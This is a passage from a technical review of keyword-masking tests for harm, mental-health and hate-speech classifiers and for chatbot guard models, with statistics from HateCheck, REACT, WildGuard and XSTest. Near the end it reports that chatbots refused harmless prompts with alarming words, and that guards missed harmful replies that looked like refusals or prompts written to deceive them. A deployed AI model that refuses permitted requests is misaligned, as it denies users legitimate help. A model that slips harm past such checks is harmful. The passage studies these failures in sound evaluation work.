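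How words are removed also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from the same texts in five ways, so any gap between the results came from the method. When BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with the mask token. For RoBERTa, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them. Both gaps exceed the median drop of about 2 points in SuiChat-CN, but Hase and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of each text, much more than a keyword list would.

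Adding masked copies of texts to the training data largely removed the damage and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. One of the five methods required too much computation to use in training, but the other four no longer differed much. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) turns this idea into a testing procedure. The model is first trained on masked text, an automatic check then confirms that each masked input resembles the training data, and a drop in performance counts only if it exceeds the drop from masking random words. This procedure removes much of the ambiguity, but it can't be applied to a classifier already trained without masked text.

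### Masked text can push a model towards one answer

Damage does not always cause errors at random. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they covered parts of the scan that did not show the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", and the same shift appeared across many scans. Missingness bias is the name for this systematic shift. To measure it, let p(c) be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p′(c) the share of masked inputs. Then, summing over all classes:

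missingness bias = Σ p′(c) × log(p′(c) / p(c))

The result is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. In a harm classifier, a shift towards "harmless" would lower recall even if the masked words were irrelevant. A shift towards "harmful" would raise recall, usually lower precision, and could hide real keyword dependence.

Recent language models show the same kind of shift. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the sentence pairs in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test, compared with 52% when the pairs were intact. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that remained:

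share kept = (masked score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22%. Correcting for the model's preferred answer raised that share to 49%. The correction subtracts each answer's average score over all the sentence pairs before choosing the answer with the highest score. For GPT-4o, the same correction reduced the loss from 28.2 to 20.9 points.

This correction needs the model's scores for each answer, which some commercial models do not provide. The corrected score also measures something different: how well the model can still tell harmful texts from harmless ones, whereas raw recall measures how many harmful texts a platform with a fixed threshold would flag. For example, if masking lowers every text's harm score by the same amount, harmful texts still rank above harmless ones and the correction restores the accuracy, but the platform would miss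 many of the harmful texts.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by training a small linear layer to convert the scores for a masked input back into the prediction for the intact one. This often worked at least as well as retraining the whole model. For a keyword test, however, the layer would have to be trained on texts with random words masked, because training it on texts with the keywords masked could cancel part of the dependence the test is meant to measure.

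### Mental-health posts without the names of conditions

Boulila and colleagues ran several of the relevant controls on their dataset of Reddit posts. Their classifier averages the probabilities from the encoders MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and RoBERTa. They first masked the forum vocabulary, then the names of conditions as well. They also trained a words-only baseline, a simple model that counts single words and pairs of adjacent words. The table gives F1 on the full test set.

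| | Macro-average | Anxiety | Depression | Schizophrenia | Suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Forum vocabulary masked | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| Condition names masked too | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.965 |
| Words-only baseline, unmasked | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 0.945 |

Masking the forum vocabulary changed almost nothing, which suggests that gaps alone do little harm. The comparison with masking condition names is not quite fair, because forum words appeared in 17.7% of the posts and condition names in 45.4%. But if gaps explained the whole loss, and the loss grew in proportion to the number of posts affected, masking the forum words should have produced a loss of about 0.036, and it produced none. However, removing forum words such as "edit" and "throwaway" may damage a post less than removing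 a condition's name, because they often stand outside the main sentences.

Nearly two thirds of the drop in the macro-average comes from schizophrenia, a class with only 75 test posts. Even without masking, the 95% confidence interval for its F1 extends about 0.08 either way. Its F1 fell by much more than that, from 0.764 to 0.537, so some loss is very likely, but the size is uncertain. The estimated loss of about 0.08 for anxiety is more reliable because that class has 781 posts.

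Masking lowered F1 for suicidal ideation by only 0.004, but open statements of wanting to die may have stayed in the posts. The masked words came from a list of conditions and related terms, and people can say they want to die without naming a condition. Boulila and colleagues published only examples from the list, but these include "suicidal", so it covered at least some suicide terms.

The class is also so large that misclassifying a few posts barely changes its F1. About 85% of the test posts belong to it, so a classifier that put every post there would have an F1 of 0.92. Even if masking had moved all 75 schizophrenia posts into this class, its F1 would have fallen by only about 0.002. The small change therefore doesn't show that the classifier recognises suicidal ideation without explicit cues. A table of which classes the masked posts moved to would show whether masking pushed them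 towards the largest class.

### Why the keyword-free subset is not a perfect control

Just over half of the posts never named a condition, and on these the classifier scored a macro-averaged F1 of 0.792. Boulila and colleagues consider this score more informative than the masked score of 0.753, because the posts are ordinary text without artificial gaps. If both scores measured performance without condition names, the difference of 0.039 would estimate how much the gaps themselves lower the score.

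This estimate is flawed because the masked test set still contains all the posts that never named a condition. Masking removed at most some forum vocabulary from those posts, so nearly all of the fall to 0.753 comes from the 45.4% that did name one. As a group, that 45.4% probably scored below 0.753 after masking, so their gap from the keyword-free posts is probably wider than 0.039.

The gap may also have little to do with damage, because the two groups contain different posts. Someone who never names a condition may describe symptoms in more detail, which would make the post easier to classify without the name. A post that names several conditions may be hard to classify with or without the names, and the keyword-free subset excludes all such posts. The mix of classes may also differ, which affects precision, and therefore F1, even if the classifier recognises each class equally well in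 both groups. Boulila and colleagues did not publish scores by class for the subset, and its schizophrenia score must be based on 75 posts or fewer.

So the effect of losing the names alone, without damage to the text, could be smaller or larger than the 0.052 difference between 0.844 and 0.792. The keyword-free score is still useful as a direct measure of how the classifier handles posts that name no condition.

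### Five chosen words against five random ones

Another experiment by Boulila and colleagues better separates the effect of removing particular words from the effect of damaging the text. They studied "rescues", posts that the combined classifier labelled correctly even though one of its three encoders was wrong. Using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how strongly each word pushes a model towards its answer, they found the five words on which the two correct encoders differed most from the incorrect one. They removed these words from 98 rescued posts and ran the classifier again. For comparison, they instead removed either five random words from the same posts, in three separate draws, or five words that all three encoders relied on.

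| Words removed | Still correct, 98 rescued posts | Still correct, 282 posts that all three encoders got right |
|---|---|---|
| Five random words | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| Five words that all encoders relied on | 85.7% | 97.9% |
| Five words on which the encoders diverged | 41.8% | 81.2% |

Removing the divergent words undid 58% of the rescues, while removing random words undid 12%. Both versions of a post lost five words, so the number of gaps cannot explain the difference. In 52 of the 57 rescues that failed, the combined classifier switched to the answer of the encoder that had been wrong.

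Damage also had a larger effect when the original answer was less secure. Random removal changed 12% of the decisions on rescued posts but under 2% on posts that all three encoders had classified correctly. A tester who measured the effect of damage on easy texts and subtracted it from the loss on difficult ones would greatly underestimate how much of that loss came from damage.

Removing the words that all three encoders relied on reduced performance little more than removing random words did (p = 0.22), perhaps because other words in the posts pointed to the same label. A small drop in performance after masking a word therefore doesn't mean that the classifier gave that word little weight.

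The experiment is a limited test of keyword dependence because Boulila and colleagues chose the words by their influence on the encoders. A large effect was therefore to be expected, and the words are not necessarily explicit cues. They also caution that the divergent words may simply have been the most informative ones. The design is still useful here, since a tester could apply it without integrated gradients by using the words on a harm list in place of the divergent words.

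### A random control that removes more than random words

Hassan's masking suite removes whole kinds of words, keeping only the parts of speech, only the function words (such as "the" and "not") or only the content words. A random control also replaces the words with their parts of speech but shuffles the order. Hassan applied these masks to two classifiers, one based on writing style and one that added grammatical features. The table shows the change in macro-averaged F1 compared with intact text.

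| What remains of the text | Style, Reddit | Style, Twitter | Style and grammar, Reddit | Style and grammar, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | −0.006 | −0.034 | +0.037 | −0.096 |
| Function words | −0.003 | −0.098 | +0.037 | −0.025 |
| Content words | −0.016 | −0.049 | +0.033 | −0.064 |
| Shuffled parts of speech | +0.003 | −0.080 | +0.049 | −0.062 |

On Twitter, the style classifier lost 0.080 under the random control, more than twice the 0.034 it lost when only the content was removed. We would expect a larger loss because the control removes the words and also scrambles the order. The result therefore doesn't show that damage matters more than missing words, or what would happen if the same number of random words were removed from an otherwise intact tweet. Scrambling didn't consistently hurt performance, since the classifier with grammar features did better on the shuffled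 version than on the ordered one.

On Reddit, no mask made a significant difference to the style classifier, which Hassan takes as evidence that its performance does not depend mainly on particular words. But it did as well on shuffled parts of speech as on the original posts, which suggests that coarse properties, such as the proportions of parts of speech, were enough for this dataset. The classifier with grammar features improved under every mask. Hassan attributes its gain on parts of speech to the removal of content, which forced it to use real sentence structure, but it gained even more when shuffling had destroyed that structure. Hassan does not state whether the classifiers kept their original weights or were retrained on the masked text, so it is unclear whether the results show what a fixed model uses or what information remains in the masked text.

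Hassan published masking results only for the two datasets with human labels. The finding that words help more with automatic labels comes from a different test, which added short character sequences to the style features. With human labels, this lowered F1 from 0.739 to 0.679 on Reddit and from 0.701 to 0.617 on Twitter. With automatic labels, it raised F1 from 0.504 to 0.567 on Twitter but lowered it from 0.681 to 0.658 on Reddit, so the average gain comes entirely from Twitter. If the pattern is real, masking should reduce performance more on datasets whose labels came from keywords, because hiding those words also hides the rule that produced the labels.

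### Controls for a sound masking test

The most important control is to mask an equal number of random words in the same texts. If a text contains three listed words, the tester masks three others in another copy, using the same replacement. The effect of the keywords beyond the damage is then:

net keyword effect = recall with random words masked − recall with keywords masked

Recall on the intact texts cancels out. Applying the same subtraction to the share of rescues that survived in Boulila and colleagues' experiment gives 88.4 − 41.8 = 46.6 points. The tester should repeat the random draw several times and match the random words to the keywords in part of speech and frequency. Without matching, many of the random words will be words like "the", whose loss may do less damage than the loss of a noun or verb. Well-matched random words carry some meaning, so the subtraction may slightly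 understate keyword dependence.

Masking harmless words is a useful second check, especially if they stand out as much as the keywords but have no bearing on the label. They should appear in about as many texts as the keywords do, unlike the forum words. The tester should also count how often the classifier gives each label before and after this masking. If the masking shifts the classifier towards one label, part of the keyword result is probably missingness bias.

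A keyword-free subset shows how the classifier performs on undamaged text without listed words. Researchers should compare its score, class by class, with the masked score for texts that did contain such words. SuiChat-CN cannot provide this control because every segment contains a signal word.

The last control is a word-counting baseline, trained and tested on both intact and masked text. It guards against the opposite mistake of assuming that a classifier with stable recall must be using context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on new sentence pairs, some written in the style of an existing benchmark and some written to avoid its best-known telltale words, such as negations. With nouns removed, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the benchmark-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed,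 including the negations, all seven models tested kept a larger share on the pairs written to avoid telltale words. A harm classifier could similarly keep its recall by using telltale words missing from the mask list. If the baseline still predicts the labels well after masking, stable recall is weak evidence that the classifier understands the rest of the text.

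## Does masking the word also remove the harm?

Masking a word can change a text's correct label. If the masked word was what made the text harmful, the masked version may be harmless, and a classifier that no longer flags it is correct. A test that keeps the original labels counts this as a miss. Masking random words does not reveal the problem, because random words are rarely what makes a text harmful. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, masked words in hateful sentences and found large losses, but about half of those sentences had probably contained a slur that was itself the insult. Their results on harmless sentences are stronger evidence of keyword dependence.

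### When the word is the insult

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or ethnicity, or at people for belonging to one. One of its test sentences calls someone "just a [slur] to me". Without the slur, nothing shows which group the writer meant, or even that the missing word was an insult, so the masked sentence is no longer hate speech by that definition. Another test sentence demands that a group shut up once and for all, with a swear word for emphasis. It still names the group and is still hostile without the swear word.

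A swear word can also be what makes a sentence harmful. In a curse on a whole group, the swear word may be the verb, and with it masked, a reader can't tell whether the writer hates the group or loves it. Whether masking removes the harm depends on the word's role in the sentence, which a word list does not record.

Suppose masking makes 30 out of 100 hateful texts harmless. A classifier that judged every masked text correctly would flag the other 70, for a recall of 70% against the original labels. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. If u is the share of harmful texts that masking makes harmless, then:

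measured recall after masking = (1 − u) × recall on texts that are still harmful + u × share of now-harmless texts flagged

The last term rewards false alarms, so the better classifier can appear to depend more on keywords.

The same problem could affect the tests on suicide risk and mental health. In SuiChat-CN, label 3 requires a specific method or plan. If the masked word was the method, the rest of the conversation may support only label 2, suicidal thoughts, so choosing label 2 would be reasonable but would lower the model's recall. In the Reddit posts, masking the names of conditions reduced performance most on the schizophrenia class, but a psychiatrist might not be able to identify the condition from the remaining text either.

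Research on detoxification (rewriting toxic text to make it civil) relies on the fact that changing a few words can remove the harm. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024) prompts a language model to find the smallest spans whose change or deletion would make a text non-toxic. If a tester masked the spans and they were correctly chosen, every masked text would be harmless, and a perfect classifier would have a recall of zero.

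### Slurs and swear words in HateCheck

HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short English sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. It has 18 tests made of hateful sentences and 11 made of harmless sentences that resemble them. Five annotators labelled every sentence. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template.

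Slurs and profanity are tested separately, and each has matching tests of harmless use. For slurs, these include reclaimed use, where members of a group use a slur among themselves without hostility. The table shows the accuracy of two BERT encoders, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and of Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity and related attributes.

| Test | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API |
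|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | 144 | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Hate with profanity | 140 | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

All three distinguished hateful from harmless swearing fairly well, but they flagged most of the reclaimed slurs. The encoder trained on Davidson correctly classified all 15 sentences that used one particular reclaimed slur and misclassified all 47 that used one of three others. Its output apparently depended on which slur the sentence contained rather than on how the writer used it.

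A post that contains a slur is not always harmful. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested classifiers on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labeled by members of the communities concerned. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. WildGuard, a guard model designed for chatbot conversations, flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the derogatory ones. A reclaimed post has no harm to remove, so if masking the slur makes the flag disappear, we can be fairly confident that the slur had caused a false alarm.

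### Masking, tagging and adding profanity

Ye and colleagues sorted HateCheck's sentences into four groups, according to whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. Three of the rules in their published table are in the wrong rows. As printed, the hateful profane group consists of harmless profanity, the harmless group without profanity consists of hateful slurs and hateful profanity, and the harmless profane group consists of all the harmless sentences. Each rule fits one of the other two rows, so this is probably a typesetting error and not a mistake in the experiment. With the rules in the right rows, HateCheck's published counts give these groups:

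| Group | HateCheck tests | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, profane | Hate with a slur, hate with profanity | 284 |
| Hateful, not profane | All other hateful tests | 2,279 |
| Harmless, profane | Harmless profanity | 100 |
| Harmless, not profane | All other harmless tests | 1,065 |

"Profanity" in this experiment therefore includes slurs, which appear in 144 of the 284 hateful profane sentences, or 51%.

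They made three edits. Masking replaced one profane word in each profane sentence with a mask token. Tagging replaced the word with the tag "profanity", which hid it but revealed that it was profane. The third edit added a general swear word, one that does not refer to any group, to the end of sentences without swear words.

The tests covered Perspective API, four general language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B) and the guard model Llama Guard 3. The four general models were also tested with step-by-step reasoning, which often reduced the accuracy lost to masking. The results are in bar charts without exact figures, so the table gives only their direction and rough size. Accuracy is the share of hateful sentences that the model flagged (recall) or the share of harmless sentences that it did not flag.

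| Edit | Accuracy on hateful sentences | Accuracy on harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity masked | Fell for every system, most of all for Perspective API | Rose sharply, often to nearly 100% |
| Profanity tagged | Fell much less, and rose slightly for Qwen 3 8B | Fell for smaller models; larger ones did better, especially with step-by-step reasoning |
| Profanity added | Hardly changed for the language models | Fell sharply |

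The masking and tagging charts rank the systems by how much their accuracy changed. Without step-by-step reasoning, masking hurt recall least for Qwen 3 14B, then, in increasing order, for Gemma 3, Llama Guard 3, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 and Perspective API.

Ye and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard 3 was more robust than the others under every edit. This seems right for harmless sentences in HateCheck, but the charts do not support it for hateful ones. Llama Guard 3 was the most accurate on harmless profanity before masking and on harmless sentences after the researchers added swear words. On hateful sentences, it had only the fifth-smallest loss of ten under masking, counting the runs with step-by-step reasoning. Under tagging, only Perspective API lost more.

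### What each edit can show

The recall lost on masked hateful sentences includes both errors and correct judgments that a sentence is no longer hateful. If masking made every sentence with a slur harmless and left every sentence with ordinary profanity hateful, a perfect classifier's recall against the original labels would fall from 100% to 49%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can "partially flip the perceived polarity label" of some sentences, but they do not estimate how many. They also acknowledge that the loss partly reflects how closely profanity and hate are linked in existing benchmarks. Scoring the 140 sentences with ordinary profanity separately would have reduced the problem, though some of those may also have been hateful only because of the swear word.

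Masking is more informative on harmless text because removing the word does not change the correct label. A complaint about a late train, for example, is harmless with or without a swear word. If a model flags it as hate only when the swear word is present, the flag was a false alarm that depended on the word, unless the gap left by masking pushed the model towards "harmless". The sharp rise in accuracy on these sentences after masking is therefore good evidence of keyword dependence.

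The evidence is weaker for Perspective API, which gained the most on harmless profanity, judging by the order of the bars. In 2020, Röttger and colleagues used its identity-attack score and found it right on 98% of such sentences, which would leave almost no room for improvement. Ye and colleagues do not say which score or threshold they used. If they used the general toxicity score, the false alarms may only show that swearing counts towards toxicity, which is a broader category than hate.

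Tagging reduced recall much less than masking did. Ye and colleagues infer that the models react to the presence of profanity more than to particular words, and they take this as further evidence of reliance on profanity. But the tag would also help a human reader, who could probably still recognise a curse from knowing that a swear word was the verb in a sentence about a group. More sentences should therefore remain recognisably hateful with a tag than with a mask, so a model that understood them would also lose less recall with tagging.

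Replacing a word with a tag can show whether a model needs the exact word, but a small drop in performance does not show whether the model uses profanity as a shortcut. The tag "[profanity]" is also a poor substitute for a slur, because calling someone "just a [profanity]" insults one person without referring to a group. HateCheck classifies that kind of abuse as not hateful.

Adding a swear word avoids part of the problem because the original sentence stays intact, so a hateful sentence is still hateful. But the lack of change in recall on hateful sentences is weak evidence that profanity doesn't affect a model, because the model may already have flagged nearly all of them, leaving recall little room to rise.

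The false alarms on harmless sentences are stronger evidence of keyword dependence, since a model that understood the sentence should usually ignore a stray swear word at the end. *Please note that I'm just an AI*, an earlier test of sixteen widely used language models, also found over-reliance on profanity. However, some of the added swear words may have changed what the sentences meant. HateCheck has 126 neutral statements about protected groups, such as one saying that the writer lives with two members of a group, and a swear word straight after such a statement could suggest disgust. These statements make up only 12% of the harmless sentences without profanity, so they probably do not explain the whole drop. Ye and colleagues do not report asking people to check the edited sentences.

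### Hate that never contained profanity

Testing on hateful texts that never contained profanity also avoids the objection, since their labels already describe the text that the model sees. Ye and colleagues did this with REACT, a dataset of Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans texts with separate labels for hatefulness and profanity. The table gives average accuracy over five target groups, with no examples in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning. The first row shows how often two annotators agreed.

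| | Hateful, profane | Hateful, not profane | Harmless, profane | Harmless, not profane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 95% | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Perspective API | 60% | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 57% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 64% | 88% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 90% | 74% | 77% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 77% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80% | 58% | 77% | 97% |

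The language models missed between a quarter and nearly half of the hate without profanity, and caught 16 to 24 points less of it than of the hate with profanity. Agreement between annotators was only 3 points lower for hate without profanity, which suggests that people had little trouble recognising it. However, annotators can agree and still be wrong, and, as with any keyword-free subset, the texts may also differ in other ways.

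Llama Guard 3's accuracy on harmless profanity was 77%, tied with Qwen 3 14B for the lowest in the table, so its advantage on HateCheck did not carry over to these languages.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt helped the smaller models recognise hate without profanity. Llama 3.1's recall on this kind of hate rose from 57% to 84%, and Qwen 3 8B's from 64% to 85%. But their accuracy on harmless profanity fell by 10 and 16 points respectively, so at least part of the improvement probably came from the models becoming more likely to flag any text.

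### Asking people to label the masked texts

The remedy is to have people relabel the masked texts and to measure the change in recall only on those they still consider harmful. No published masking test of a harm classifier appears to have done this, or to have measured how accurately people recognise harm in masked text. Two studies of toxic language give some idea of what relabelling might find.

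The closest comparison comes from a competition to build detoxification systems, described in Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*. One simple baseline deleted every word on a list of toxic terms. For 100 texts in each language, crowd workers compared the original with the edited version and chose the more offensive one, or neither. A vote for the original scored 1, a vote for neither 0.5 and a vote for the edited version 0.

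The baseline scored 0.848 in English and 0.685 in Spanish. Different mixes of votes can produce the same score, so these results correspond to ranges. People found the original more offensive in roughly 70% to 85% of the English comparisons and 37% to 69% of the Spanish ones. In the rest, voters did not think deletion had made the text less offensive, although some of those texts may have had no listed word to delete. Deletion also affected the meaning. Workers judged that the two versions meant much the same in 63% of the English pairs and 83% of the Spanish ones.

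These figures can't be used to correct a masking test, because a less offensive text may still be harmful. The organisers had also looked for vulgar texts without hateful insults to people or groups, so the share of texts that become harmless could be much higher for slurs.

Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, asked three people to highlight the toxic words in each of about 11,000 posts that earlier raters had found toxic. About 5,000 of the posts had no word that a majority highlighted. Some of those posts were toxic because of their overall message, which masking a few words would be unlikely to change. The new annotators may not have found others toxic at all. When five people rated a sample of 87 posts, a majority considered only 51 toxic.

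When a post contained toxic words, people treated those words as part of the harm. Pavlopoulos and colleagues examined 1,354 posts in which a model had found toxic words and which crowd workers had rewritten to be civil. The workers had changed every one of those words in all but six posts. They could also change the rest of the post, so this doesn't show that removing the words alone would have been enough to make the posts civil.

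Collecting five labels for each of HateCheck's 284 hateful profane sentences after masking would take 1,420 judgements. This would cost about $500 at the rate Pavlopoulos and colleagues paid for a more laborious task ($21,089 for 59,486 judgements). The annotators should follow the original definition of hate and should not see the unmasked sentences. The tester would keep a sentence as hateful if at least four of the five annotators still labelled it so, which is HateCheck's own standard, and then compare the classifier's recall on those sentences before and after masking.

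Sentences that the annotators now consider harmless are also useful, because any that the classifier still flags are false alarms that the original labels would have counted as successes. The tester should also publish how many sentences are in each group, since few may still count as hateful.

Annotators may guess that a visible gap hides a slur and label the sentence accordingly. To check for this, the tester could show a second group of annotators a version with a neutral word in the gap, such as "person" in place of a slur. If the two groups often disagree, the gap itself is conveying some of the harm.

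## Do the guard models that screen chatbots rely on keywords?

Guard models react to particular words, but most of the evidence comes from tests other than masking, and many of the words don't name harms. Tasawong and colleagues searched a guard's training data for words that predict the label and found ordinary ones such as "what" and "how". Their experiments show that such words can change a guard's output. They also argue that these words explain where a guard does well or badly on benchmarks, but their figures support this claim much less strongly.

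Other researchers have counted how often guard models wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Some recent guards very rarely do, but this doesn't show that they would catch harm expressed without such words.

### Finding the words that predict a label

Tasawong and colleagues ranked words by local mutual information (LMI), which is high for a word that is both common and strongly associated with a label:

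LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is the share of all words in the training data that are occurrences of w in prompts with label y. p(y | w) is the share of w's occurrences that fall in prompts with that label, and p(y) is the share we would expect if the word had no connection with the label. The logarithm is positive if the word is associated with label y, zero if it is associated with neither label, and negative if it is associated with the other label.

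Suppose the training prompts contain 10,000 words, half in safe prompts and half in harmful ones. Three words might score as follows, using natural logarithms.

| Word | Uses in safe prompts | Uses in harmful prompts | LMI with the label "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "how" | 180 | 20 | 0.018 × log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.0106 |
| A rare word | 5 | 0 | 0.0005 × log(1 / 0.5) = 0.0003 |
| "it" | 150 | 150 | 0.015 × log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 |

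The rare word predicts the label perfectly, but "how" scores about 30 times higher because it helps predict the label for many more prompts. This makes LMI a reasonable way to look for shortcuts, since a model gains more in training from a fairly reliable rule that applies often than from a perfect one that rarely applies.

Tasawong and colleagues applied the measure to WildGuard, whose training data is public. The five entries most strongly associated with safe prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". They attribute this to synthetic training data, in which safe prompts are typically questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. Accordingly, the words associated with harmful prompts include "write", "create" and "generate", along with words as common as "the" and "to".

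Many of these keywords are therefore not explicit cues. A guard that relied on them would be using a shortcut, but masking words that name harms might not reveal it, because a command to write something would still be a command after the harmful topic was masked.

### Keywords without a sentence

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether the keywords affect the output of two guards, WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. For each guard, they used its training data to find the 100 words most strongly associated with harm, then drew between 1 and 100 of them at random to form meaningless strings. The strings request nothing, so they counted any flag as a false alarm. Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of harm-associated words grew, compared with strings of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

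The strings keep the keywords and remove everything else, which shows whether the keywords alone are enough for a guard to flag them. A masking test does the reverse and shows whether the guard needs the keywords. A guard could flag many of the strings and still catch harmful prompts after masking, because it might use the sentence whenever there is one.

The strings are also unlike anything in normal use, so a guard's response to them may be a poor guide to how it responds to real prompts. The comparison with random words only partly addresses this, because LMI selects common words while a model's vocabulary contains many rare ones. The two kinds of string therefore probably differed in familiarity as well as in their association with harm. Strings of equally common but neutral words would have been a better control.

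Words associated with safe prompts can also push the verdict toward safe. Guards that judge a chatbot's replies have a related weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that surface signs of refusal can make many of these guards pass a harmful reply as harmless. In two training datasets they examined, replies that refused a harmful prompt were almost always labeled harmless.

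### Do keyword shares explain the benchmark scores?

Tasawong and colleagues tested six guards on six benchmarks. WildGuard had the highest average recall, 93.6%, but its average precision was only 69.2%. To explain the differences between benchmarks, they measured the percentage of words in each set of prompts that came from WildGuard's two keyword lists.

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmful prompts |
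|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 85.1% | 92.6% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| ORBench | 99.2% | 39.9% | 14.6% | 28.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.8% | 58.2% | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| ToxicChat | 91.2% | 57.4% | 10.7% | 30.5% |
| XSTest | 91.5% | 98.4% | 29.4% | 13.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 99.0% | 68.8% | 3.7% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard's training data | | | 33.0% | 34.4% |

They conclude that WildGuard catches harmful prompts well when their share of harm-associated words is close to that in its training data, and that it wrongly flags harmless prompts when they contain fewer safe-associated words than was typical of its training data.

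The recall figures do not support the first part. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between recall and the share of harm-associated words is −0.02. WildGuardTest and JailbreakBench both match the training data almost exactly on this measure, yet WildGuard had its lowest recall on WildGuardTest and nearly its highest on JailbreakBench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the low recall to prompts written to deceive a guard. That is plausible, but it means that something other than the keyword share determined the result.

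The evidence for the second part is weak. Across the six benchmarks, precision has a correlation of 0.62 with the share of safe-associated words in harmless prompts, but with so few benchmarks, a correlation of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Without XSTest, it falls to 0.20.

Precision is also a poor measure of false alarms here, because it depends on the share of a benchmark's prompts that are harmful. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, so WildGuard's precision was just 57.4% even though it flagged only roughly 5% of the harmless ones. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and WildGuard's precision there was higher, at 68.8%, even though it flagged 45% of the harmless ones. The low precision on ORBench is partly due to Tasawong and colleagues using only the hard subset of its harmless prompts.

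Comparing false alarms directly gives mixed results. WildGuard flagged 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are rich in question words, and 45 of JailbreakBench's 100, which are commands, as the keyword explanation predicts. For NemoGuard, the explanation predicts more false alarms on XSTest, because harm-associated words on NemoGuard's own list make up 29.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 5.0% of JailbreakBench's. But NemoGuard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 15% of the harmless prompts on XSTest and 26% on JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts may be harder to tell from harmful ones, whatever words a guard has learned.

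XSTest also shows that WildGuard cannot be relying on these lists alone. Safe-associated words make up 36.2% of XSTest's harmful prompts, more than the 29.4% in its harmless ones, and harm-associated words make up about 13% of both. A guard that only compared the two lists would do about as well as chance or slightly worse, but WildGuard caught 183 of the 200 harmful prompts with three false alarms. It must have used other information, which could be the prompt's meaning or more specific words too rare for the top 100.

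The experiment with meaningless strings is therefore the better evidence that keywords influence these guards. It is harder to tell how many of the guards' mistakes on real prompts are caused by keywords. Tasawong and colleagues found that subtracting an estimate of the keywords' effect changed both precision and recall, which suggests that keywords cause some of these mistakes.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

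The XSTest benchmark measures false alarms using 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. It also includes 200 harmful prompts for comparison. *XSTest* (2023) originally used the prompts to find chatbots that refused safe requests. It attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain safety-related words and phrases. For example, one version of Llama 2 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, replying that the question was not meaningful.

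Researchers now use the same prompts to test guards. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* that their guard, LR-GUARD, flagged 4% of the harmless prompts and caught 95.5% of the harmful ones. LR-GUARD is a faster version of ARBITER, which they introduced in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). ARBITER writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt and the most plausible harmful one, then compares them before giving its verdict. LR-GUARD learns to make the same comparison in its internal states, without writing it out.

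The table sets these two guards beside five from Tasawong and colleagues' tests, whose false alarms follow from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | False alarms on 250 harmless prompts | Recall on 200 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3 (1.2%) | 91.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7 (2.8%) | 77.0% |
| LR-GUARD | 10 (4.0%) | 95.5% |
| ARBITER | 12 (4.8%) | 97.0% |
| NemoGuard | 38 (15.2%) | 92.5% |
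| ShieldGemma | 49 (19.6%) | 86.5% |
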